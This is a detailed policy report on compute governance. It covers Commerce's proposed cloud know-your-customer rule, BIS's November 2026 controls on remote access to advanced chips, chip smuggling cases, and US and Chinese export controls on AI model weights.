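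The definition of such a model was very broad. It covered capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and writing disinformation, and aiding one aspect of an attack was enough. Almost any language model can draft a phishing email, so Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later, and a model that met them would count. According to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), these might include a threshold for the computing power used in training.

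Executive Order 14110 had already set a stopgap definition, which required more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data center capable of 10^20 operations per second. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would just reach that speed. At 40% of full speed, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. This would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the provider would certainly know about the order. But a customer who used 20,000 of these chips for five months could perform as many operations and fall outside the definition because the cluster would be too slow.

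Knowledge had the same broad meaning as in the export rules, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by not asking. Commerce gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs a contract to train a model whose specifications meet the conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign one partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe that it will spend them on such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, but learns during training that the model will meet the conditions after all.
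- A US company trains a large model for a foreign client on its own equipment in somebody else's building. The company doing the training must report it.

In all four cases, the company learns about the model from a contract, an investment or its own work. Learning about a model is harder when a customer rents thousands of chips without saying why. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain companies, told Commerce that providers could not monitor what customers ran and lacked the staff to judge whether a model met the conditions.

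That was probably too pessimistic about large runs. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues concluded that providers could likely recognize large-scale training, and measure the computing power it used, from billing records and basic technical data they already had. They agreed that a provider couldn't check what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code or data.

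The rule's definition was based on a model's capabilities, but providers could only check the size of a training run. More computing power usually makes a model more capable, but even a provider that followed the rule perfectly would not have learned whether a particular model had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack into a power station.

### The objections and Commerce's replies

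The Coalition's April 29, 2024 comment sets out the main objections at length. Its estimates call for some caution because they come from an industry that would have borne the costs.

Commerce had expected an identity check to take 20 minutes. The Coalition put Commerce's estimate at $39 per check and compared it with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Commerce would have let providers choose cheaper methods for low-risk customers. But Commerce's own estimates varied widely, from 25 to 1,837 affected firms and from $270,672 to $171.7 million in annual costs. One Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program.

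The Coalition argued that providers would collect sensitive information from nearly everyone, including people who just wanted to start a blog. Commerce had said its definition included proxy services, and the Coalition feared this might cover the VPNs that people under repressive governments use for safety. It also predicted that customers would move to foreign providers, which could offer lower prices and ask fewer questions. American companies would then lose business, it said, and the US government would see less of what those customers were doing.

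The most serious objection was that the checks might not work, because professional hackers can buy stolen identities. The Coalition quoted a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse. Commerce conceded that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits.

Commerce's published replies address 21 comments on an earlier notice from 2021, many of which had raised the same points. Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, let each provider design its own program, offered the exemption, and left foreign subsidiaries of American providers out of the proposal. It refused to exempt small companies because attackers could use a small provider as easily as a large one. It responded to the concern about customers leaving for foreign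 rivals only by saying that it had tried to keep costs down. An agency normally answers comments on a proposed rule when it issues the final version, so the 2024 commenters may never have received a formal reply.

### What became of the proposal

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The duty to identify foreign customers still had a legal basis because it came from an order Trump issued in 2021. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities cites the 2021 order but not Biden's.

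Commerce could therefore have finalized a narrower rule, but there is no clear sign that it did. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in a copy from March 18, 2025. A proposed rule is not binding, so American cloud providers probably have no general duty to identify their customers today, and no duty under this rule to report foreign training runs. It is less clear whether Commerce has formally abandoned the idea, since agencies can leave a proposal pending for years.

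Cloud providers still have narrower duties. They must avoid dealing with sanctioned persons, and BIS's export rules for advanced chips can make it necessary to check who uses certain data centers remotely.

### The research case for checking large customers

A few months before Commerce published its proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed thorough checks on the few customers, American or foreign, who used about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the day. Commerce's rule would have covered a foreigner renting the cheapest server available but not an American training the largest model in the world.

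Part of Egan and Heim's argument was about export controls. At the time, Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The United States can't take back a chip or control its use once it reaches China, but a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would push China to build its own capacity. They preferred to require licenses for large amounts of computing power sold to companies on the Entity List.

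They also wanted the government to know who was building the most capable models, wherever those companies were based. A provider would verify the customer's owners and directors, ask what the computing power was for, and watch for use that didn't match the answer. It would have to report some customers to the government, such as one with unclear funding or one that asked for far more computing power than the best current models needed.

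Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into an approximate number of operations without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before passing the checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading developer or about as much.

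In 2024, Heim and colleagues regarded Commerce's proposal as a start on record keeping and recommended extending it to large American customers. Providers could then verify what customers told the government and help enforce the rules. For example, a provider might withhold a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. This works less well when the developer owns the data center or is closely tied to the company that does, as many leading developers are. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover such internal use too, but the company would then be checking itself.

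In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a more drastic use of customer checks, which would help trace who was using chips as part of a worldwide system for halting training above a set amount of computing power. They noted that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. This problem affects all of these schemes. Egan and Heim also acknowledged that some smaller, specialized models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons, and their checks would miss those models.

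### How far the comparison with banking goes

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, and Egan and Heim drew several lessons from their history. American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, a practice known as structuring.

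An AI developer could likewise spread its work over several accounts or providers. Providers could catch this by comparing their customers, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Structuring is harder with computing power than with cash, though. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but a large training run works best on thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and would lose much of that speed if split across providers.

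In other respects banks have an easier job. A bank can see a payment's amount, sender and recipient, and those facts are often what make it suspicious. A cloud provider sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Training a large model is also normally legal, and any harm comes later, when someone uses the model. By then the customer may have moved the weights elsewhere, and closing the account would not recover them.

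Banks also work within a much larger system. The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards, and a network of 166 national financial intelligence units shares information about suspected crime. The 2024 federal budget funded 350 staff at FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the American rules. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Commerce had planned on two full-time employees to monitor compliance with its rule. Even with the support banks have, criminals still hide behind shell companies.

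## Remote access to controlled chips and the November 2026 rule

Under Commerce's 2024 proposal, the government would have learned which foreign companies were renting American computing power. The export rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they couldn't lawfully buy, and the proposal wouldn't have changed that. BIS closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026, when it began to require licenses for chips going to data centers with large Chinese customers.

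### Why renting a chip was not an export

The EAR control items, whereas computing time is a service. BIS applied this distinction in a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written answer to a company's question about how the rules apply), concluding that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. In 2011, BIS added that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign network administrators come across customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.

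BIS confirmed its position in 2014 and applied the same reasoning to hosted software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let people abroad use software on its US server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

A Chinese developer that needed a license to import a thousand advanced chips could therefore rent the same chips in Malaysia and send its training data over the internet. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Korean news report *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026).

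The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then require a license for the rental directly. In mid-November the Korean report mentioned only the House vote, so the bill had probably not become law by then.

BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the bill. Under the rule, whether a shipment of chips needs a license depends partly on who will use them remotely, though cloud access is still not an export in itself. This approach lets BIS rely on its existing power over goods, but it also requires chip suppliers to know about their customers' customers.

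### The guidance of 2025 and 2026

BIS had already warned in May 2025 that existing end-use controls could apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China or elsewhere in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for such a company, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US person who helped with the training could also need one. A provider that already had the chips might need permission to use them this way.

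The condition about military or weapons use limited the warning's effect. A cloud provider may know that a customer is Chinese and is training a language model, but it rarely knows whether an intelligence agency will use the model later. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie wrote in January 2026 that BIS had historically "not broadly regulated mere remote access" (quoted in Robinson, 2026, *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips*).

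BIS also published new red flags for the chip trade in May 2025. One was a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls. Another was a data center that couldn't confirm it had the power, cooling and space to run what it had ordered. A supplier can check both without knowing anything about the customer's models.

A year later BIS had to clarify a simpler point. Since 2023 it had required licenses for advanced chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but its decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, had left companies unsure which earlier requirements survived. On May 31, 2026 BIS confirmed that a license was necessary whenever the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary was, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI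 Chip Loophole* (2026) reports. Lawyers saw this as a clarification more than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

After May 2026, it was clear that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy the chips, but it could still rent them from somebody else.

### What section 744.24 requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These "covered companies", as this report calls them, are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent that is. Nearly all of the commercially important ones are Chinese.

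The control applies to the chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content is unavailable to anyone who knows of the forbidden use, so a server assembled in Taiwan around American chips needs a license just as the chips would.

Knowledge has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, and BIS has made it hard for suppliers to claim ignorance. BIS expects them to collect the results of each data center's checks on its customers' ownership. If the data center can't or won't provide them, that is a red flag, and Robinson explains that BIS will presume the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the red flag. A supplier therefore can't simply accept a data center's promise that it has no Chinese customers.

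"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. Only the computing power that covered companies get counts toward the threshold, so a huge data center with one small Chinese customer can stay below it.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. A cloud provider therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 400 chips in Oslo and another 400 in Warsaw.

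The rule also covers later changes of use. A data center may buy its chips without expecting any Chinese customers, then sign one up two years later. If that takes it over the threshold, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license, even if they had no part in the original sale.

Data centers that were already over the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS mainly intends to cut off their supply of new chips, perhaps because penalizing them for a service that its own opinions had allowed would be harder to defend. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments,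 so operators' past arrangements may not be safe.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because some of the largest Chinese users of computing power run shops and video apps. It also means the operator has to find out what the customer is running and notice if that changes, since the same chips can usually train a language model.

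### Licenses for five more countries

Separately from the data center control, suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They need the license even if the data center has no Chinese customers. An early report of the plan also listed Norway and South Africa.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this license as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the US companies must file these reports, but Morrison Foerster and Robinson both say that whoever ships the chips must file them. In practice, the buyer will have to supply much of the information.

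The exemption covers only the country requirement. If an American cloud company in Singapore rents more than 12 million TPP to covered companies, its suppliers still need a license under section 744.24.

### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers, but BIS doesn't use that figure.) A combined TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to just under 758 H100s.

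H100s normally come in servers of eight. A data center could rent at most 94 of these servers, or 752 chips, to covered companies without exceeding the limit. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading developers. The interim definition in Biden's 2023 order required a cluster equal to about 50,000 H100s at the same speed per chip. Running at 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than five years to perform the 10^26 operations in that definition. Renting them would cost about $13 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data center.

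A covered company could still train a model similar to DeepSeek's V3 on rented chips under the limit, without anyone needing a license. V3 was close to the best models of its time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained the model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. This would take about five months on 752 H100s, which fit under the limit.

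The rule also counts how many chips a customer rents, but not for how long. A customer that rents 800 H100s for one night has the same TPP as one that rents them for a year, although the one-night customer can do far less with them. This would be a sensible point to raise in comments to BIS.

### A data center with two Chinese-owned tenants

Suppose a Norwegian company runs a data center near Oslo with 5,000 H100s. It rents 400 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company and 350 to a Berlin game studio whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Neither tenant is headquartered in China, but both are covered companies because of their parents.

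Together they rent 750 chips, or about 11.87 million TPP, so the data center is below the threshold. The game studio then asks for one more server, whose eight chips would bring the total to 758, or 12,000,656 TPP, just over the threshold.

This assumes the operator must count its covered tenants together. BIS's preamble, the explanation that precedes the rule's text, refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If each tenant counted separately, both would be far below the limit. A careful operator would count them together until BIS says otherwise, because counting them separately would let a data center serve any number of Chinese tenants with 700 chips each.

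Before it hands over the extra server, the operator can apply for a license, which BIS will consider case by case, refuse the studio's request, or ask what the chips are for. The studio's 350 chips presumably wouldn't count if they only ran a recommender system for its online shop. The operator would want more than the studio's word for this, and it would need to keep checking how the chips are used.

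If the operator hands over the server without a license, the operator itself will probably have violated the rule. Its other tenants may also suffer, because the license requirement depends on what the data center does and appears to cover every advanced chip that a supplier knowingly ships there, including those for a Norwegian hospital. The operator therefore has a reason to keep Chinese customers in a separate facility, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider this.

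Ownership can be less clear than in this example. The Singapore software company discussed earlier had two corporate shareholders, one with 30% and the other with 25%. If both are Chinese, Chinese companies own a majority of it, but it may have no single parent. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so it may not cover this company. Anthropic would bar the company anyway under its own policy. BIS still expects data centers to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries, so the operator should record both shareholdings and why it decided that neither brings the company under the rule.

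If the data center were in Malaysia, the Norwegian operator's suppliers would need a license for any new advanced chips, even if the operator evicted both tenants.

### What a developer has to do

An AI developer that rents chips abroad will have to tell the data center where its ultimate parent is headquartered. This is easy for most American developers, but accounting for whom they work for is harder. BIS says in the preamble that the rule also covers computing power that a data center's customer from elsewhere uses on behalf of a covered company. So if a British developer trains a model for a Shanghai bank on rented chips in Norway, the chips may count toward the data center's total. The developer should resolve this before it signs a contract with the bank, since the data center may have promised its suppliers that it has no such customers.

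A developer buying chips for its own data centers abroad should expect suppliers to ask for its customer checks, including information about owners, and to delay the shipment if anything is missing. An American developer building in one of the five countries must also give the supplier evidence of its US headquarters and the details for the monthly reports. If the developer ships the chips itself, it files the reports and must get any required license in its own name.

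A developer that rents out spare computing power has the most to do. It needs to:

- establish the headquarters and ultimate parent of every customer, and ask whether the customer is acting for somebody else;
- keep a running total of the TPP available to covered companies across all linked sites;
- stop any allocation that would take the total over the limit without a license.

The last two are engineering tasks as much as legal ones. Cloud systems often assign chips automatically, and a customer may be able to double its order at any hour. A compliance officer who reviews the totals monthly would find a violation only after it had happened. The developer would do better to have the software that assigns the chips enforce a limit somewhat below 12 million, which only a few named people can raise.

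The total can also change without any new rentals. If a company from Shenzhen buys one of the developer's existing customers, all of that customer's chips start to count toward the total. The developer therefore has to repeat its ownership checks, and its contracts should require customers to report a change of parent company.

### Whether model access counts

It is less clear whether the rule reaches a developer that sells only API access to its models and doesn't rent out chips. Chips in a data center process each prompt a customer sends, so if the customer is Chinese-owned and the data center is abroad, the data center could be providing computing power "to or for" a covered company.

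BIS's preamble gives some support to this reading. Robinson's list of ways a customer can act on behalf of a covered company includes training models for it, taking part in that training, and "providing models to it". An API is the most common way to provide a model. BIS also says that it is concerned with running advanced models, not just training them.

On the other hand, "providing models" could mean handing over a trained model that the covered company then runs itself. An API customer gets only the model's answers, can't choose what the chips run, and usually couldn't use the chips to train a rival model from scratch. The 2014 opinion on hosted software also supports this reading, and Wiley's lawyers think the new rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

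An earlier BIS rule was more explicit. It created a program under which approved foreign data centers could receive advanced chips without individual licenses. As of August 2026, the program's terms, as CustomsMobile reprints them, did not prohibit API access or renting out chips for inference (running a trained model). These would become prohibited only if BIS restricted data centers in the United States in the same way. But the terms were tied to the control on model weights, which the November rule repealed, so a developer can't safely rely on them.

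Ordinary API sales probably don't count, but a developer with large Chinese-owned customers shouldn't rely on that reading without asking BIS. Even if API sales do count, few sellers would reach the threshold if BIS counts only the capacity that customers use. For a developer serving its API from 10,000 H100s in one foreign data center, covered companies would have to use more than 7.5% of the cluster. If BIS instead counts every chip that might answer a customer's request, a single small customer could be enough, which would be a strange result.

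How many covered customers a developer has also depends on its own policies. Anthropic already bars majority Chinese-owned companies, so it should have few to count. A developer that checks only where its users are located could have many, such as Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore, and wouldn't know how much capacity they used.

The location of the servers may also matter. BIS describes its target as foreign data centers, and buying chips in the United States for use in the country isn't normally an export. A developer might be able to use servers in Texas for a covered customer it couldn't serve from Norway. That would hardly satisfy lawmakers who want to keep Chinese companies away from American chips, and the Remote Access Security Act could close this gap too.

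### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Covered companies already needed a license to receive the chips, and renting gives them much the same computing power. BIS says they could use that power to build models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said it wanted to bring the rules for remote access closer to those for physical shipments.

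This argument is strong if one accepts the controls on chip sales, because a ban on buying chips achieves little when anyone can rent them instead. But the rule goes further than Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, which would require licenses only for large rentals to companies on the Entity List. The rule covers every company with a Chinese parent, listed or not. How close the rule comes to a ban depends on how many licenses BIS grants, which is not yet known.

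The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This is a practical problem for companies, which will be asking BIS to interpret a text that other agencies drafted.

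The economic complaints come mostly from Asia. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) reports that Malaysia had attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

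Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although no deal had been reported cancelled. Banks were asking for export control clauses before they would lend. This probably strengthens the rule, since a data center operator will find it harder to ignore its bank than a distant American regulator.

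### What checks on buyers missed in a smuggling case

These checks work only if the chips go to the data center named in the paperwork. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced cases in Texas in which chips went elsewhere. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified documents about the goods and the recipients, and received more than $50 million from China.

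Prosecutors charged two other men. In one alleged scheme, intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in places like Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan", and the shippers declared the chips as ordinary computer parts.

A seller that screened only its direct buyer could easily have missed this, because the buyer was an American company not on any list, and a sale within the United States normally needs no export license. The seller would have learned more by asking where the chips would run and who was paying. $160 million buys more than 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each, and that many chips need several megawatts of power. A genuine buyer can name the building and show a contract for the electricity. A bank could also have asked why a small trading company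 was receiving tens of millions of dollars from China.

The November rule would have done little about such a scheme, because smugglers who lie about where the chips are going can also lie about who rents them. The rule targets companies that keep the chips where they said they would and rent them out. A supplier may face both smuggling and remote access with the same customer. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson describes reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

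If these suspicions are correct, the rentals may have been lawful before November 19, but shipping the chips to China without a license was illegal. A supplier could detect the rentals from a list of tenants and their parent companies. To find missing chips, someone would have to visit the data center and compare the serial numbers in the racks with those on the invoices.

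## Model weights as a controlled export

The November 2026 rule repealed 4E091, the only US export classification written for model weights, while making it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips. The classification had existed for less than two years, and BIS had never enforced it. A month before the repeal, China had proposed export restrictions on its own largest models.

Model weights are hard to control because they are easy to copy. A model with 2.2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up about 2.2 terabytes at eight bits per parameter, which fits on one hard drive. Sending it abroad over a 10-gigabit connection takes about half an hour. The sender keeps the original, so nothing looks missing, and no government can recall the copy.

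### What 4E091 covered

BIS created export classification 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The classification covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order.

BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in blocking an export when the buyer can download something better for free. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open models improved. *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the rule by the Chinese think tank 赛迪智库, describes the models still controlled as certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses.

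BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also controlled weights produced in foreign data centers with advanced chips subject to the EAR. A company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed a US license to send the weights to China, even if no American had worked on the model. Fine-tuning the model or storing each weight in fewer bits would not have exempted it.

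The license requirement was worldwide, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization exempted many transfers among allies. It covered companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or one of 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Such a company could receive weights in a third country, as long as that country was not Macau or in Country Group D:5. For example, a British company could have kept a copy in India but not in China.

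To use the exception, the company had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of the security guidelines BIS had written for its program of approved foreign data centers. The facility didn't need to be in the program.

Exporting weights under this exception required less paperwork than exporting chips. A chip exporter had to get a signed certification from the recipient, and had to send it to BIS if the recipient's chips would reach a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. Neither requirement applied to weights. A developer could have copied a frontier model to a qualifying site abroad without telling BIS, and the developer's own records would have been the main evidence that it had met the conditions.

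BIS also added a red flag for cloud providers. If a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company from outside the allied group, it was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer said yes, the provider had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation. This was a much lighter duty than the reporting Commerce proposed in 2024. A dishonest customer could answer no, although the provider would have had that answer on file.

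### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. But BIS made the announcement in a press release, which can't amend the Code of Federal Regulations, so 4E091 remained in it.

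BIS had planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in its mid-2026 review that BIS still hadn't formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

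By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had questioned whether the press release was enough. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rules take effect. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule, and on May 12, 2026 GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce did.

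According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO reasoned that an agency can normally choose which cases to pursue, but BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone in the future. This suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company the rule covered, so BIS couldn't treat it as a matter of internal procedure. GAO took Commerce's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" as further evidence. GAO did not review the planned rescission because Commerce had not yet taken the formal steps to rescind the rule.

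GAO can't force BIS to enforce a rule, and BIS didn't change its policy. But Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. A developer that had sent covered weights abroad since May 2025 without a license or an exception might therefore have broken a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce. The government has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory decide to enforce the rule. Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which bans further dealings with an unlawfully exported item and might have covered updating or running the copy abroad.

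A penalty was unlikely, because any company would have cited the press release in its defense. Pillsbury still advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule. This was sensible for developers in particular, because classifying a few large models takes little work.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. A developer no longer has to check whether its weights fall under 4E091, but it should keep records of earlier transfers for the full five years, because repealing a rule doesn't necessarily excuse past violations.

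### What still restricts weights in the United States

Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, no published US rule requires a license for weights just because the model is large. Published weights are generally outside the EAR. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, including its usual limits on destinations, end users and end uses. Sanctions also apply to them.

BIS can also control a particular model by letter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter covered access to the models as well as their weights. It set no general threshold that other developers could check their own models against.

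The new rule on remote access may stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in Malaysia to train a model there. But if the company trains the model under a license or on a cluster below the limit, no US rule specifically stops it from sending the weights to China.

### China's draft restrictions

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The proposal is a draft, but the announcement requires companies, effective immediately, to register exports of these technologies in the meantime.

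The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes the battery technologies that the ministries added in July 2025. The new draft covers large models, agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks), computing clusters and information processing. It would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26.

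The thresholds are in an annex. According to 荣智慧 (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also restrict exports of models that are trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and used to provide services, and it would ban exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data". A small model could therefore be harder to export than a much larger one, depending on what each was trained on.

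Like the American rule, the draft exempts technology that is already public. 荣智慧 lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The draft wouldn't restrict the open versions of the first two, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore not exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below that threshold. It ranks in the top ten, but it is open too.

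*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) reports that a developer that wants to publish a restricted model in the future would need only an automatic license. This seems an odd way to keep dangerous models from foreigners, because a company could release its weights worldwide almost as soon as it filed the form, but would need a full license to install them at one foreign bank.

The policy makes more sense as a way to keep control of valuable technology that Chinese companies have not chosen to share. 荣智慧 traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent developer that began in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

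The ministry also gives a safety reason. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI that writes and mutates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. The draft would ban exports of this technology outright. The spokesperson also denied that the revision targets any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of China's competition with Washington.

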